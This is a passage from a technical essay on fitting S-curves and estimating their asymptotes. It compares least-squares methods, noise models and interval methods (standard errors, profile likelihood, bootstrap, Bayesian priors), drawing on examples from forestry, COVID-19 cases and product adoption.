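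The growth rate also has to be estimated, since the data give only levels at certain dates. MAA's *Logistic Growth Model*, a teaching page that uses the US census, estimates growth in 1900 from the change between 1890 and 1910. CEC describes a simpler rule, due to the statistician Harold Hotelling, that divides each period's gain by the level at its start. Hotelling's rule works only if the periods are short. In the example of 50, 70 and 80, growth is 40% at a level of 50 and 14.3% at a level of 70, and the line through those points reaches zero at 81.1, while the logistic through the same readings has its asymptote at 85.6. If each gain is instead divided by the level at the end of the period, the rates at 50 and 70 become 20/70 and 10/80, and the line reaches zero at 85.6, as it should. This version is exact for any logistic if the readings are equally spaced.

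Early points on a Hubbert plot can be erratic because the cumulative total in the denominator is still small, so the estimate can depend on where the forecaster starts the line. In a guest post on the site Peak Oil Barrel, Minqi Li declined to use the method for China's coal because the ratio of annual to cumulative production had not yet settled into a steady decline, even though production might already have peaked in 2013.

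### Nonlinear least squares

Modern software usually fits the untransformed curve. *Nonlinear least squares* adjusts all the parameters together until the sum of squared residuals is as small as possible. No formula gives the answer directly, so the program improves a guess in steps:

1. It starts from a value for each parameter and calculates the residuals.
2. It works out how far a small change in each parameter would move the curve at every reading.
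3. It treats those effects as proportional to the size of the change, which turns the problem into a linear regression, and solves for the best change in all the parameters at once.
4. If the new values reduce the sum of squares, it keeps them. If not, it tries a shorter step in a more directly downhill direction.
5. It repeats the process until the changes become negligible.

The fourth step is the main feature of Marquardt's method. *Parameter Estimation of Nonlinear Growth Models in Forestry* (Fekedulegn, Mac Siurtain and Colbert, 1999) used this method to fit growth curves to ten heights from a stand of Norway spruce in Scotland, from 7.3 metres at age 20 to 20.0 metres at age 64. The table compares the fitted asymptotes with those from the three-point formula, which uses only the heights at ages 20, 40 and 60 (7.3, 13.9 and 19.0 metres).

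| Curve | L from three readings | L from least squares, ten readings | Residual standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential with offset | 36.3 m | 34.5 m | 0.13 m |
| Gompertz | 25.5 m | 25.7 m | 0.13 m |
| Logistic | 22.5 m | 22.9 m | 0.18 m |

The three-point values are close enough to make good starting values here because the heights contain so little noise. The exponential and the Gompertz fit about equally well, even though their ceilings are almost nine metres apart.

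Fekedulegn and colleagues chose simpler starting values. They set L to the highest reading and k to the average growth per year divided by that reading. The first and last heights give a starting k of 0.014 a year. The fitted values were 0.014 for the exponential, 0.036 for the Gompertz and 0.059 for the logistic, so a starting value can be far from the fitted one and still lead to an answer. Archontoulis and Miguez (2015), in *Nonlinear Regression Models and Applications in Agricultural Research*, suggest other sources of starting values, including published values, a plot of the data and the straight-line methods. If none of these helps, the program can try a large grid of combinations and start from the best one.

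The search is easier if it covers only k and t0, with L calculated directly for each pair. The curve can be written as y = L·F(t), where F is the fraction of the asymptote L reached by time t. For any given k and t0, F is known at every reading, and the least-squares value of L is the sum of F·y divided by the sum of F².

Sometimes the program stops at a solution that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall. Day noted that this happens when the data cover too little of the curve, and that different starting values can then lead to different answers. The usual remedy is to run the fit from several sets of starting values and keep the one with the smallest sum of squares.

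In other cases the program does not converge on an estimate. In Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a standard routine stopped without finding a fit for simulated data that ended before the inflection point. Allowing more steps does not always help, because many combinations of a higher ceiling and a later inflection point may fit almost equally well. Even when the program reports convergence, Archontoulis and Miguez advise checking that the estimates are plausible and treating very large standard errors as a warning.

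Bounds on the parameters can keep the search away from impossible values, such as a negative k or a market share above 100%. But if the fitted ceiling is exactly 100% because the forecaster did not allow anything higher, the bound has determined the estimate, and the forecaster should report this.

The Richards curve is harder to fit because changes in L, k and t0 can largely offset a change in ν. The American Fisheries Society's *Individual Growth*, a guide to fitting fish lengths, reports considerable difficulty finding starting values that worked. When the curve was refitted to many resampled versions of the data to measure the uncertainty, 97 of the fits did not converge. Yet the four growth curves compared in the guide were hard to tell apart on a plot.

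The way the formula is written can also affect the fit. Fekedulegn and colleagues fitted the Richards curve to the spruce heights in more than one notation. In one, the search ended with ν at 0.00003, practically a Gompertz, and L at 25.5 metres. In another, usually called the Chapman-Richards curve, it ended at the equivalent of ν = −0.51, with L at 28.3 metres. The predicted heights in the paper imply a sum of squared residuals of about 0.12 for the first fit and 0.11 for the second, so the first search stopped before reaching the best curve. Its notation absorbs the ν in front of the exponential into another parameter, so the search could have passed zero only if ν and that parameter had changed sign together. The formula given earlier avoids this problem by keeping ν in front of the exponential, though the program still needs the Gompertz formula when ν is exactly zero.

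A safer procedure is to fix ν at several values in turn and fit the other three parameters each time, as Porthiyas and colleagues did for their mice. The forecaster can then see how much L changes with ν, which a single best fit would not show.

### The noise model

Least squares on the original scale gives a three-point error the same weight anywhere on the curve, which suits noise of constant size. But if readings are typically off by 10%, the typical error is 0.9 at a level of 9 and 8.1 at a level of 81. The second error is 81 times larger when squared, so the largest readings dominate the fit. Fitting ln y instead gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The assumption about how readings scatter around the curve is called the *noise model*, and changing it can change the estimated asymptote.

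Suppose a forecaster knows the timing of a curve and takes readings when it should be at 10%, 50% and 90% of its asymptote, L. The readings are 12, 45 and 81, which give separate estimates for L of 120, 90 and 90.

| Noise model | Best estimate of L |
| --- | --- |
| Constant size (least squares on y) | 90.3 |
| Poisson (for counts) | 92.0 |
| Constant percentage (least squares on ln y) | 99.1 |

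On the original scale, the first reading is 3 points above a curve with a ceiling of 90, so it has almost no influence. On the log scale it is 33% above it, and it raises the ceiling by nine points. The Poisson model, a standard choice for counts of independent events, gives a result between the two because it assumes that the variance equals the expected count. A real fit would also adjust k and t0, and the log scale could just as easily lower the ceiling.

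*Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (Murphy, Maclaren and Simpson, 2023) recommends choosing the noise model case by case. It warns that assuming normally distributed errors with constant variance can lead to negative predictions for quantities that cannot be negative, such as a population density. A log-normal model, which multiplies the curve by random positive factors, prevents this. Its fitted curve follows the median reading rather than the mean, which is nearly 5% higher when typical errors are about 30%.

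Knowing how the readings were produced can help in choosing an error model. *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (2020) notes that a Poisson model often works for new cases. Survey shares need a different model because, under simple random sampling, their scatter is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share. The scatter is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. For a given sample size, a smartphone share of 35% would be about 1.7 times as noisy as one of 91%. Least squares on the original scale would therefore give the later, higher readings too little weight, and taking logarithms would give them even less.

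Fitting on the log scale can also give inaccurate estimates when the errors are normal. *Fast Bayesian parameter estimation for stochastic logistic growth models* (2013) tested models on data that included logistic growth with simulated normal errors. Only the models that assumed normal rather than log-normal errors gave average estimates close to the true values.

The straight-line methods also make assumptions about noise. A regression on ln(L − y) assumes that errors are a constant percentage of the remaining gap, so they become very small near the ceiling. The errors in Day's oat yields did not shrink this way, which is why a small difference between yields became such a large outlier. The logistic transformation assumes that errors are small at both ends of the curve and largest in the middle. This may be roughly right for some survey shares, but it describes most other series poorly.

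The simplest check is to plot the residuals against the fitted values. If the residuals fan out as the level rises, the noise is not constant. Archontoulis and Miguez say that ignoring this may have little effect on the parameter estimates but can make confidence intervals severely misleading. The three-reading example shows that the estimates can also suffer, particularly when there are few data. Forecasters can also estimate the noise model along with the curve. Lee, Lu and Horng (1992), in *Technological forecasting with nonlinear models*, included a power transformation in their S-curve fits, which allows scales between the original and the logarithmic. *A likelihood-based framework for simultaneously learning both noise and growth dynamics* (2026) uses neural networks to learn the growth law and the noise together, with the logistic, Gompertz and Richards models as test cases.

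### Correlated errors

All of these noise models usually assume that the errors in successive readings are independent. Running totals break that assumption, since each total contains all the earlier errors. Even if the weekly errors are independent and equally large, the errors in the totals after 10 and 11 weeks have a correlation of 0.95. The typical error in the total also grows, reaching five times that of a single week after 25 weeks.

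Least squares treats each total as independent evidence about the curve, so after an early overcount the fit tends to raise the asymptote to match the inflated totals. The residuals will probably still look small, because a flexible S-curve can follow an error that changes slowly. In simulations by King and colleagues, models fitted to cumulative counts badly underestimated the noise in the simulated data, which is one reason their confidence intervals were too narrow.

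*Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R_0 of Ebola* (2016) also found that fits to cumulative counts appeared more precise without being more accurate. It simulated outbreaks and estimated how quickly each one grew. Across the simulated outbreaks, the estimated growth times ranged from 17.0 to 30.1 days with cumulative counts and from 16.6 to 28.5 days with new cases. Although the two kinds of data did about equally well, the regression's error estimate for an individual fit was smaller with cumulative counts.

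Fitting the gain in each period, rather than the running total, removes the correlation between errors that summing the gains creates. The expected gain is L·[F(t) − F(t − 1)], so the parameters are the same as in a fit to the total. Some correlation may remain, for instance if a recession holds sales below the trend for several years or if the chosen curve has the wrong shape. Archontoulis and Miguez recommend plotting the correlation between residuals against the time that separates them. If neighbouring residuals still tend to have the same sign, the forecaster should first check whether a different curve removes the correlation. If it doesn't, the forecaster can add the correlation to the noise model, as Lee and colleagues did.

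## How much of the curve must be seen before its asymptote can be estimated

Even with a good fitting routine and the right noise model, readings from the early part of an S-curve contain very little information about its ceiling. The algebra of the logistic shows why. If the curve starts at y0 at time zero, it can be written as

1/y = exp(−kt)/y0 + (1 − exp(−kt))/L

Early on, nearly all of 1/y comes from the first term, which does not contain L. Holding y0 and k fixed and differentiating both sides with respect to L gives

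dy/dL = (y/L)²·(1 − exp(−kt))

The last factor is close to 1 once the series is well above its starting value. Raising the ceiling by 10% then increases a reading by about 1% when the series is at a tenth of its ceiling, and by about 5% when it is at half.

The corresponding derivative for the rate constant is dy/dk = t·y·(1 − y/L), which is large in the middle of the curve and approaches zero near the asymptote. The table compares the two effects for a curve that starts at 1% of L.

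| Level, as % of L | Change in reading if k is 10% higher | Change in reading if L is 10% higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | 23% | 5% |
| 90% | 7% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

Sandberg and colleagues cite a more formal analysis by Aidan Daly and colleagues that found the same reversal. Early data are informative about k but not L, and the opposite is true of late data.

### What refitting hides

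These figures are too optimistic because a forecaster also has to estimate k from the same readings. Suppose a series follows a logistic curve from 1 towards a ceiling of 100, and someone proposes a ceiling of 200. With k unchanged, the proposed curve would miss the last reading by the amount in the second column below. If k can change, the proposed curve can pass through both the first and last readings, and the third column gives the widest gap between the two curves over that span.

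| Last reading | Miss with k unchanged | Widest gap after adjusting k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 73 | 25 |

When the series has reached 10, a curve with twice the ceiling and a 2% lower rate constant is almost indistinguishable from the original. At 25, the gap between the two curves would still be well within the margin of error of most surveys.

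Early data can fit a higher ceiling with a later inflection point about as well as a lower ceiling with an earlier one. While y is small compared with L, the logistic is close to L·exp(k(t − t0)). Doubling L and moving t0 later by 0.69/k leaves this expression unchanged. If k is 0.4 a year, doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point 1.7 years later gives practically the same early curve.

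Sandberg and colleagues plot the mean squared error as a surface over L and t0. For a slightly noisy sigmoid seen only at the start, the surface is nearly flat over a wide area, so a vast range of combinations fit about equally well. As readings accumulate, the flat area narrows to a long valley. The valley shrinks to a single lowest point only when the readings cover enough of the curve.

Many early readings are a poor substitute for later ones. A reader of Cook's post on fitting logistic curves simulated 10,000 readings from the left tail of a curve, none above about 12% of the ceiling. The 90% interval for the rate constant was narrow (0.91 to 1.01, where the true value was 1), but the ceiling and the inflection point remained poorly determined.

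The latest readings matter most for the ceiling, so an error in one of them can change the forecast substantially. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* shows this for French COVID-19 cases between 4 and 20 March 2020. Logistic fits changed more when days were missing from the end of the series than from the start. R², the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, was above 0.99 in every case, so it did not reveal that the forecasts were unstable.

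### Tests on data known to be logistic

Simulation can measure the error in an estimated asymptote when the forecaster has the right curve. Sandberg and colleagues took a logistic with growth rate k = 1, ceiling L = 1 and midpoint t0 = 0. They sampled it at five times from t = −5 to t = −1, by which point the curve has reached 27% of its ceiling, and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They estimated L with a Bayesian method, which starts with a *prior* (how probable each value is considered before seeing the data) and reweights it by how well each value fits the readings. Their prior made every L between 0 and 2 equally probable. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of L was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when the forecaster knew that k was 1.

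Sandberg and colleagues conclude that knowing the growth rate, k, helps, and it does improve the average estimate. But the individual estimates were more scattered when k was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14. Combining the average error with the scatter gives a typical error of about 0.19 with k known and 0.18 with k unknown, so knowing k would not have helped a forecaster with only one series. The prior also makes both results look better than they should. Its average is exactly 1, which is the right answer, so a forecaster could have got it without using the readings. Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than these averages suggest.

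Cook's own test used the same curve and noise but no such prior, with 16 readings at random times. The routine failed with readings up to t = −2, as mentioned earlier, and with readings up to the inflection point at t = 0. With readings up to t = 2, where the curve reaches 88% of its ceiling, the estimates of L ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With readings up to t = 3, at 95% of the ceiling, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Taking more readings over the same periods narrowed the range of estimates where the routine had worked, but it still failed where it had failed before.

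*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports a much larger study with a more encouraging conclusion. Modis and Alain Debecker made some 35,000 fits to simulated data. They generated points along logistic curves, added random deviations, and tried to recover the original curve by minimising χ², the sum of squared residuals, with each residual divided by the expected error of that reading before squaring. They varied the number of points, the size of the errors and the portion of the curve covered. The resulting look-up tables give the uncertainty in the ceiling, the rate and the inflection point for a given level of noise and length of history, so a forecaster can see what accuracy to expect before fitting a curve.

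Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to within 10%, the ceiling will be uncertain by less than 20%. The study's abstract and Modis's book *Prediction* (1992) both give a confidence level of 90% for this rule, but his 2007 paper on the strengths and weaknesses of S-curves gives 95%. The 90% figure is probably right, because the two earlier accounts are closer to the study. If the errors in the estimated ceiling are roughly normal, a 95% interval would be about ±24%.

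The rule leaves out the number of readings, which matters a lot. The next table is a rough theoretical check based on the same kind of sensitivities as above. The check uses a true ceiling of 100 and 20 equally spaced readings, which start at 1% of the ceiling and have independent errors of typically 10% of each reading.

| Last reading, as % of L | Standard error of the estimated ceiling | Range containing about 90% of estimates |
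| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 66% | 34 to 294 |
| 50% | 23% | 68 to 146 |
| 75% | 11% | 84 to 120 |
| 90% | 7% | 89 to 112 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the approximation behind it breaks down when the uncertainty is this large. On these assumptions, 20 readings would have to cover about three-quarters of the curve to achieve the accuracy expected under the rule at half. If the data ended at half, achieving that accuracy would take about 80 readings. The rule looks better if 10% is the largest error rather than the typical one. If errors are spread evenly between −10% and +10%, 20 readings up to the halfway point give a range of about 80 to 124.

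Cook's failure at the halfway point is also consistent with the rule, because the noise had a constant size, 5% of the ceiling, rather than being proportional to the reading. At t = −4 that is nearly three times the reading and 28 times a 10% proportional error. The ceiling can therefore be estimated earlier from series with proportional errors, such as many sales figures, than from series with errors of constant size.

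*Prediction* reports that in the look-up study's parameter errors, a slower growth rate goes with a larger ceiling. The estimates come from noisy versions of the same curve, and they are correlated because, as explained earlier, a lower k can make up for a higher L. The correlation is therefore no evidence that fast-growing products have smaller markets, although *Prediction* takes it to imply that accelerated growth means a lower ceiling.

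Some modellers use a much stricter rule. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020), a post by a data scientist who used to model the effects of drugs, reports that a fit was considered poor unless the data reached at least 95% of the maximum effect. That standard makes sense in a laboratory, where the experimenter can give a higher dose, but a forecaster who waited for 95% of the ceiling would have only the last 5% of the growth left to forecast.

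### Rules that depend on the fitted ceiling

All these rules are hard to apply in practice because they require the forecaster to know how much of the curve the data already cover. That depends on the ceiling, which the forecaster is trying to estimate.

In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, Tátrai and Várallyay (2020) used the fitted ceiling, rather than the true one, to judge when a forecast becomes reliable. They took Chinese regions where the first wave had ended, fitted the curve to the first 10 days of data, then the first 11, and so on, and compared each estimate with the final number of cases. Around day 10 the estimates were usually 10 to 50 times too high, and they came down over the next 10 to 20 days. The ratio R, the fitted ceiling divided by the latest reading, fell along with the error. They concluded that a forecast becomes reliable when R drops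 below 3, which means the series has passed a third of its *fitted* ceiling.

"Reliable" overstates the accuracy of these estimates. When R was between 2 and 3, the fitted ceiling could be up to twice the true one, and when R was 2, it was 1.3 to 1.7 times the true one. The errors were moderate only when R was below 2, after the series had passed half the fitted ceiling. These figures come only from outbreaks that had already levelled off, mostly under severe restrictions, so the sample excludes any region where growth picked up again.

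The rule's weakness is that a fit can produce a low R by placing the ceiling too low. Tátrai and Várallyay's forecasts of 27 March 2020 gave Brazil a final total of 5,288 cases and an R of 1.55, well within the range the rule treats as reliable, but Brazil went on to record tens of millions of cases. The forecasts assumed that testing and social behaviour would not change, which explains part of the error, but R could not have shown that this assumption was about to fail. Sandberg and colleagues note the large underestimates in this work and would trust a one-third rule only if the ceiling came from independent evidence.

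A high R can be just as uninformative. The fitted total was 967 for Honduras, which had 68 cases, and 999 for Eritrea, which had 6. Many other places with few cases had fitted totals just below 1,000, which suggests that the fitting routine had barely moved from its starting value. For Angola, the fit put the halfway point in September 2022, after the 95% point in January 2021.

Sandberg and colleagues describe a different pattern, in which early estimates of L drift towards twice the current level. On a logistic curve, this places the inflection point at the present. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection date kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real inflection point, around day 20. A forecaster can check for this by refitting the curve to the series cut off at earlier dates. If the estimated inflection date has moved a month later with each month of data,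 the estimate is not evidence that growth is about to slow.

An S-curve is close to zero or close to its ceiling most of the time, so the halfway point is the least likely place to find it. Sandberg and colleagues point this out as a flaw in guessing that the ceiling is twice the current level, though they also give a statistical argument for that guess when nothing is known about the ceiling.

The Chinese fits erred in the opposite direction, probably because of the formula. Tátrai and Várallyay's curve replaces the exponential in the logistic with a power of time, so its early growth follows t^p rather than exp(kt). Exponential growth eventually outpaces any fixed power of time, so fitting this curve to a series that is still growing exponentially reveals no sign of a limit. The direction of the error therefore depends on the formula and the fitting method as well as on the stage of growth.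 *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that more standard methods can still be biased downward when the data cover 30% of the curve, close to the one-third rule's threshold for a reliable forecast.

### When the shape of the curve is unknown

So far the forecaster has at least known the formula. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the more serious problem is not knowing it. They construct S-curves for which no amount of early data would help, using the damping function

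H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

H stays at 1 until y reaches L/2, so growth is exponential up to that point, and then H falls linearly to zero. They draw the curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The curves with ceilings of 2 and 5 are identical until they reach 1, so before then they could not be told apart even from unlimited noise-free readings. Percentage growth in these curves begins to fall only at the inflection point, so there is no earlier decline to extrapolate.

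Seeing a curve up to its inflection point does not determine its asymptote either. In another example, four curves follow the same logistic up to a level of 0.5, where they all have their inflection point. Above that level, H falls with slopes of −1, −1.5, −2 and −3, and the curves level off at 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67 respectively. A forecaster who had seen the curves only up to 0.5 would have predicted a ceiling of 1 for all four.

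These functions are artificial, but a population with different groups can behave similarly. Sandberg and colleagues simulate two epidemics in a population split into a small group (10% of people) and a large group (90%). In the first epidemic, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group are immune, and people in both groups become infectious after one day. In the second, 10% of the small group and nobody in the large group is immune, but people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. The case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. At most 25% of the population can catch the disease in the first epidemic, compared with 99% in the second. A new product might follow the same pattern if its first buyers are enthusiasts, whose purchases are little evidence of how many other people will want one.

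Less extreme differences in shape also matter. A logistic can be fitted to three equally spaced readings from a curve whose true ceiling is 100, with the first reading at 10 and the last at 50. The fitted ceiling is 66 if the curve is a Gompertz and 196 if it is a Richards curve with ν = 2. Both errors are well beyond the 20% that Modis and Debecker's rule allows at the halfway point, even though the readings contain no noise.

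The example also casts doubt on Sandberg and colleagues' suggestion to treat an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound if damping grows linearly or faster as y rises, and as an upper bound if damping sets in quickly at low levels. When a logistic is fitted to data with little noise, the curve's shape has the opposite effect. On a Gompertz curve, damping sets in early and growth slows sharply at first, so the logistic extrapolates that slowdown to a ceiling that is too low. With ν = 2, damping is slight at first, and the fitted ceiling is too high.

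### Modis and Sandberg on the same evidence

Modis thinks that logistic forecasts are useful as long as they come with correct error estimates, and calls them "neither magical nor useless". A forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates, for example, proved 18% too low after ten years. Critics presented this as a failure, but Modis replied that the error was smaller than the one expected from the look-up tables.

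Sandberg and colleagues reply, in effect, that the ±20% depends on the chosen formula. When early data cannot determine the ceiling, fitting a formula with only three parameters still produces one, but with "spurious certainty". Modis and Debecker's simulations cannot answer this objection, because they fitted a logistic to every series after generating it from a logistic. Their tables give the error due to noise when the formula is correct, and the Gompertz example shows that a wrong formula can cause a much larger error. A range taken from the tables is therefore best read as the smallest uncertainty a forecaster can reasonably claim. Methods such as profile likelihood, which look for all the ceilings compatible with the data, have the same limitation if they consider only one formula.

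Much of the disagreement is about whether logistic growth is a law. Modis treats it as one. In a passage about technologies that replace one another, *Prediction* argues that when the data depart from the model, the explanation should lie in how the forecaster used the model, not in the model itself. If that were right, only the error due to noise would matter. But forecasts cannot test a rule that attributes every failure to the forecaster, and the success of the logistic in some markets is not a good reason to assume it in others.

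In practice the two positions are fairly close. Modis, too, wants forecasters to have good reasons for expecting logistic growth. Sandberg and colleagues think that advising people never to forecast with S-curves is too purist for those who have to make decisions, and they recommend using as much knowledge of the subject as possible. They also accept that half of the curve can be enough in one case, when the forecaster knows that the curve is symmetric and the ceiling is therefore twice the level at the inflection point. For a new product, the forecaster would have to know that the last buyers will come in at the same pace as the first ones did, which sales up to the halfway point cannot show.

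## Putting a range on the asymptote

A forecaster with a single series doesn't know the true ceiling, which was known in the simulations, and has to estimate a range from the readings. Four methods are common, but on early data one can give a range of about ±30% while another gives no upper limit.

The three-point example shows why. The exponential with offset that passes through its readings of 50, 70 and 80 has a ceiling, L, of 90. Suppose each reading has an independent, normal error with standard error s. The curve fits all three readings exactly, which leaves no residuals from which to estimate s, so s has to come from elsewhere, such as the sample size of a survey. Pew's margin of error of ±1.8 points corresponds to an s of about 0.9.

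### The standard error printed by software

Fitting software calculates how far a small change in each reading would move the estimate, then assumes that larger changes have proportional effects. In the example, a small increase in the first reading raises L by the same amount. The same increase in the second reading lowers L by four times that amount, and in the third raises it by four times that amount. The standard error of L is therefore s·√(1 + 16 + 16), or about 5.7·s. If s is 1, the 95% range is 90 ± 11.3, or 78.7 to 101.3.

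L does not change in proportion to the readings. Raising the last reading from 80 to 84 moves L up by 27 points, while lowering it to 76 moves L down by only 11. Both ends of a symmetric range are therefore too low here. The range also depends on which form of the formula the software fits. If the software estimates 1/L and the forecaster converts the result back, the same readings give a range of 80.0 to 102.9.

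Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, compared standard-error ranges with profile likelihood ranges, mostly for parameters from synthetic biology. The standard-error range was too wide for one parameter and too narrow for another. For a third, it was finite even though the data did not bound the parameter on one side.

### Profile likelihood

A profile likelihood range contains every ceiling that fits the readings acceptably well once the other parameters have adjusted to it. The forecaster finds it as follows:

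1. Fix L at a trial value.
2. Refit the other parameters, here A and k, and add up the squared residuals.
3. Divide the sum by s² and subtract the same quantity for the best fit overall, which is zero in this example.
4. Keep the trial value if the result is below 3.84.
5. Repeat with higher and lower values until the result passes 3.84 on each side.

The cut-off is 1.96², the square of the usual multiplier for a 95% range. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* gives the same rule as a drop of 1.92 in the logarithm of the likelihood. Murphy and colleagues typically try 20 values on each side of the best estimate.

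With s at 1 and L fixed at 100, the best curve passes through 50.3, 69.1 and 80.8. The squared residuals add up to 1.5, so 100 stays in the range. With L fixed at 120, the sum is 5.4, so 120 is outside the range. The table compares the complete ranges with those from the standard error.

| Standard error of each reading | 95% range from the standard error of L | 95% range from the profile likelihood |
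| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 84 to 96 | 85 to 97 |
| 1 | 79 to 101 | 82 to 111 |
| 2 | 67 to 113 | 78 to about 630 |
| 2.5 | 62 to 118 | 76 to no upper end |

The standard-error and profile ranges nearly agree when the readings are precise. As the noise grows, the standard-error range widens steadily, while the upper end of the profile range rises sharply until the range has no finite upper limit.

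The upper end of a range can also be an artefact of the limits placed on a parameter. In *Geometric analysis*, the upper end of the 95% range for the radius at which a tumour's core starts to die coincided with the size of the largest tumour observed. The paper therefore suggests that the data give only a lower bound for this radius.

### When the range has no upper end

The upper end disappears because each curve turns into an unbounded one as L grows. For the logistic, this follows from the formula used earlier:

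1/y = exp(−kt)/y0 + (1 − exp(−kt))/L

As L goes to infinity the last term vanishes, which leaves y = y0·exp(kt), a pure exponential. The exponential with offset can be written as

y = y0 + (L − y0)·(1 − exp(−kt))

The exponential with offset has initial slope m = k·(L − y0). If L grows while m stays the same, k shrinks towards zero and the curve approaches the straight line y0 + m·t. On a Gompertz curve, ln y follows an exponential with offset, so in the same limit ln y approaches a straight line and y approaches a pure exponential.

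The range for L therefore has a finite upper end only if the readings rule out the unbounded curve. *Driving the Model to Its Limit* (Maiwald, Hass and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to simplify models in biology. The method is to increase a poorly determined parameter towards infinity and accept the simpler model that results unless the data contradict it.

In the example, the unbounded curve is a straight line. The bend in the readings, 50 − 2·70 + 80, is −10, and on a straight line it would be zero apart from noise. Its standard error is √(1 + 4 + 1)·s = √6·s, where s is the standard error of one reading. The readings rule out the line at the 95% level if 10 is more than 1.96·√6·s, so s must be below about 2.1. Fitting the line directly gives the same limit. The fitted line passes through 51.7, 66.7 and 81.7, and its squared residuals add up to 16.7, which equals 3.84·s² when s is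 about 2.1.

As their asymptotes increase without limit, the logistic and Gompertz curves approach a pure exponential, which fits these readings less well. So the ranges for their asymptotes have a finite upper end until s reaches about 2.8.

Sometimes the only valid range for the asymptote has no upper end. Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter* that for some parameters no valid confidence interval has a finite expected length. Dufour (1997) extended the result in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* to a broader class, including ratios whose denominator can be zero. The three-point formula for L is such a ratio, because its denominator, the bend, can be zero.

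Suppose a procedure for estimating a ceiling always produces a finite range, and that for noisy readings from a straight line, 99% of the upper ends are below 500. If a curve's ceiling is so far above 500 that the curve can't be told from that line over the observed period, the procedure will produce practically the same ranges and miss the true ceiling about 99% of the time. Dufour says such ranges have zero coverage because, although they may work well for strongly bent curves, no coverage level above zero is guaranteed for all curves. Neither corrected standard errors nor a bootstrap that always gives finite ranges can fix this. Ranges based on likelihood ratios, including those from the profile, can avoid the problem.

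The cause is noise in the data. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, show that error-free case counts would determine all the parameters of a Richards or Gompertz curve. With real counts, the range estimated for a parameter may have no upper limit until more data arrive. Wieland and colleagues call a parameter practically identifiable when its range is finite, but a finite range can still be too wide to help with planning, such as a ceiling between 78 and 630.

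If the range for the asymptote has no upper limit, the forecaster can still report the lower limit. An external ceiling, if one exists, can serve as the upper limit.

### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates how much the estimated ceiling would vary if the data were collected again. One version draws new data sets from the readings or residuals. Another, the parametric bootstrap, simulates them from the fitted curve and a noise model. The forecaster refits the curve to each new set and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the estimated ceilings as a 95% range. In the example, with s at 1, the parametric version gives almost the same range as the profile likelihood.

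Resampling the readings is risky for an unfinished curve, because some of the new data sets will leave out the latest readings, which matter most. Simulation avoids this but relies more heavily on the noise model. *Characterizing two outbreak waves of COVID-19 in Spain using phenomenological epidemic modelling*, for instance, simulates case counts with Poisson noise, which implies a typical error of only about 3% at 1,000 cases.

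A tutorial for the forecasting toolbox *GrowthPredict* shows how narrow the range can be. It fitted a Richards curve to the first ten weeks of the 2022 monkeypox outbreak in the United States, then refitted it to 300 simulated data sets. The refits gave a range of about 8,300 to 11,000 cases for the final size of the outbreak, but the country had recorded about 30,000 by early 2023. Every simulated data set came from the fitted curve, so the range did not account for the possibility that the curve itself was wrong.

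Some refits will not converge, as happened with 97 of the Richards refits to fish lengths mentioned earlier. The forecaster should first try new starting values, since the search may have failed. But if an unbounded curve fits a simulated data set at least as well as any curve with a ceiling, the right estimate for that set is infinity, and it should stay in the count. In the example with s at 2.5, about 5% of simulated data sets have no downward bend, so more than 2.5% of the estimates are infinite and the 97.5th percentile is infinite too. Dropping those refits would give a finite upper end of about 260, but only because the infinite estimates were left out. If the forecaster keeps them, the range has no finite upper end once s exceeds about 2.1, as with the profile likelihood.

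Agreement between refits can also be misleading. If many ceilings fit equally well, a search may stop close to its starting values, so refits that share those values can give similar answers. In *Uncertainty analysis for non-identifiable dynamical systems*, Fröhlich, Theis and Hasenauer (2014) found that the bootstrap gave misleading results for parameters that even perfect data could not determine.

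### Bayesian ranges

A Bayesian fit produces a *posterior* distribution, which is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled to total 1. A 95% range (usually called a credible interval) contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the prior puts a finite maximum on the asymptote, the range is always finite, but the prior may determine its upper end.

As L grows, the likelihood levels off at that of the unbounded curve, a straight line or exponential, instead of falling to zero. If the prior treats all ceilings up to infinity as equally probable, the posterior's total is infinite and cannot be rescaled to 1. Modellers therefore choose a maximum for L, and that choice affects the result. The table gives approximate posterior medians for the example with s at 2.5. A *uniform* prior gives equal probability to every interval of the same width, and a *log-uniform* prior gives equal probability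 to every doubling. The calculation assumes uniform priors for the curve's levels at the first and last readings.

| Highest ceiling allowed | Median with a uniform prior | Median with a log-uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 460 | 190 |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 460 |

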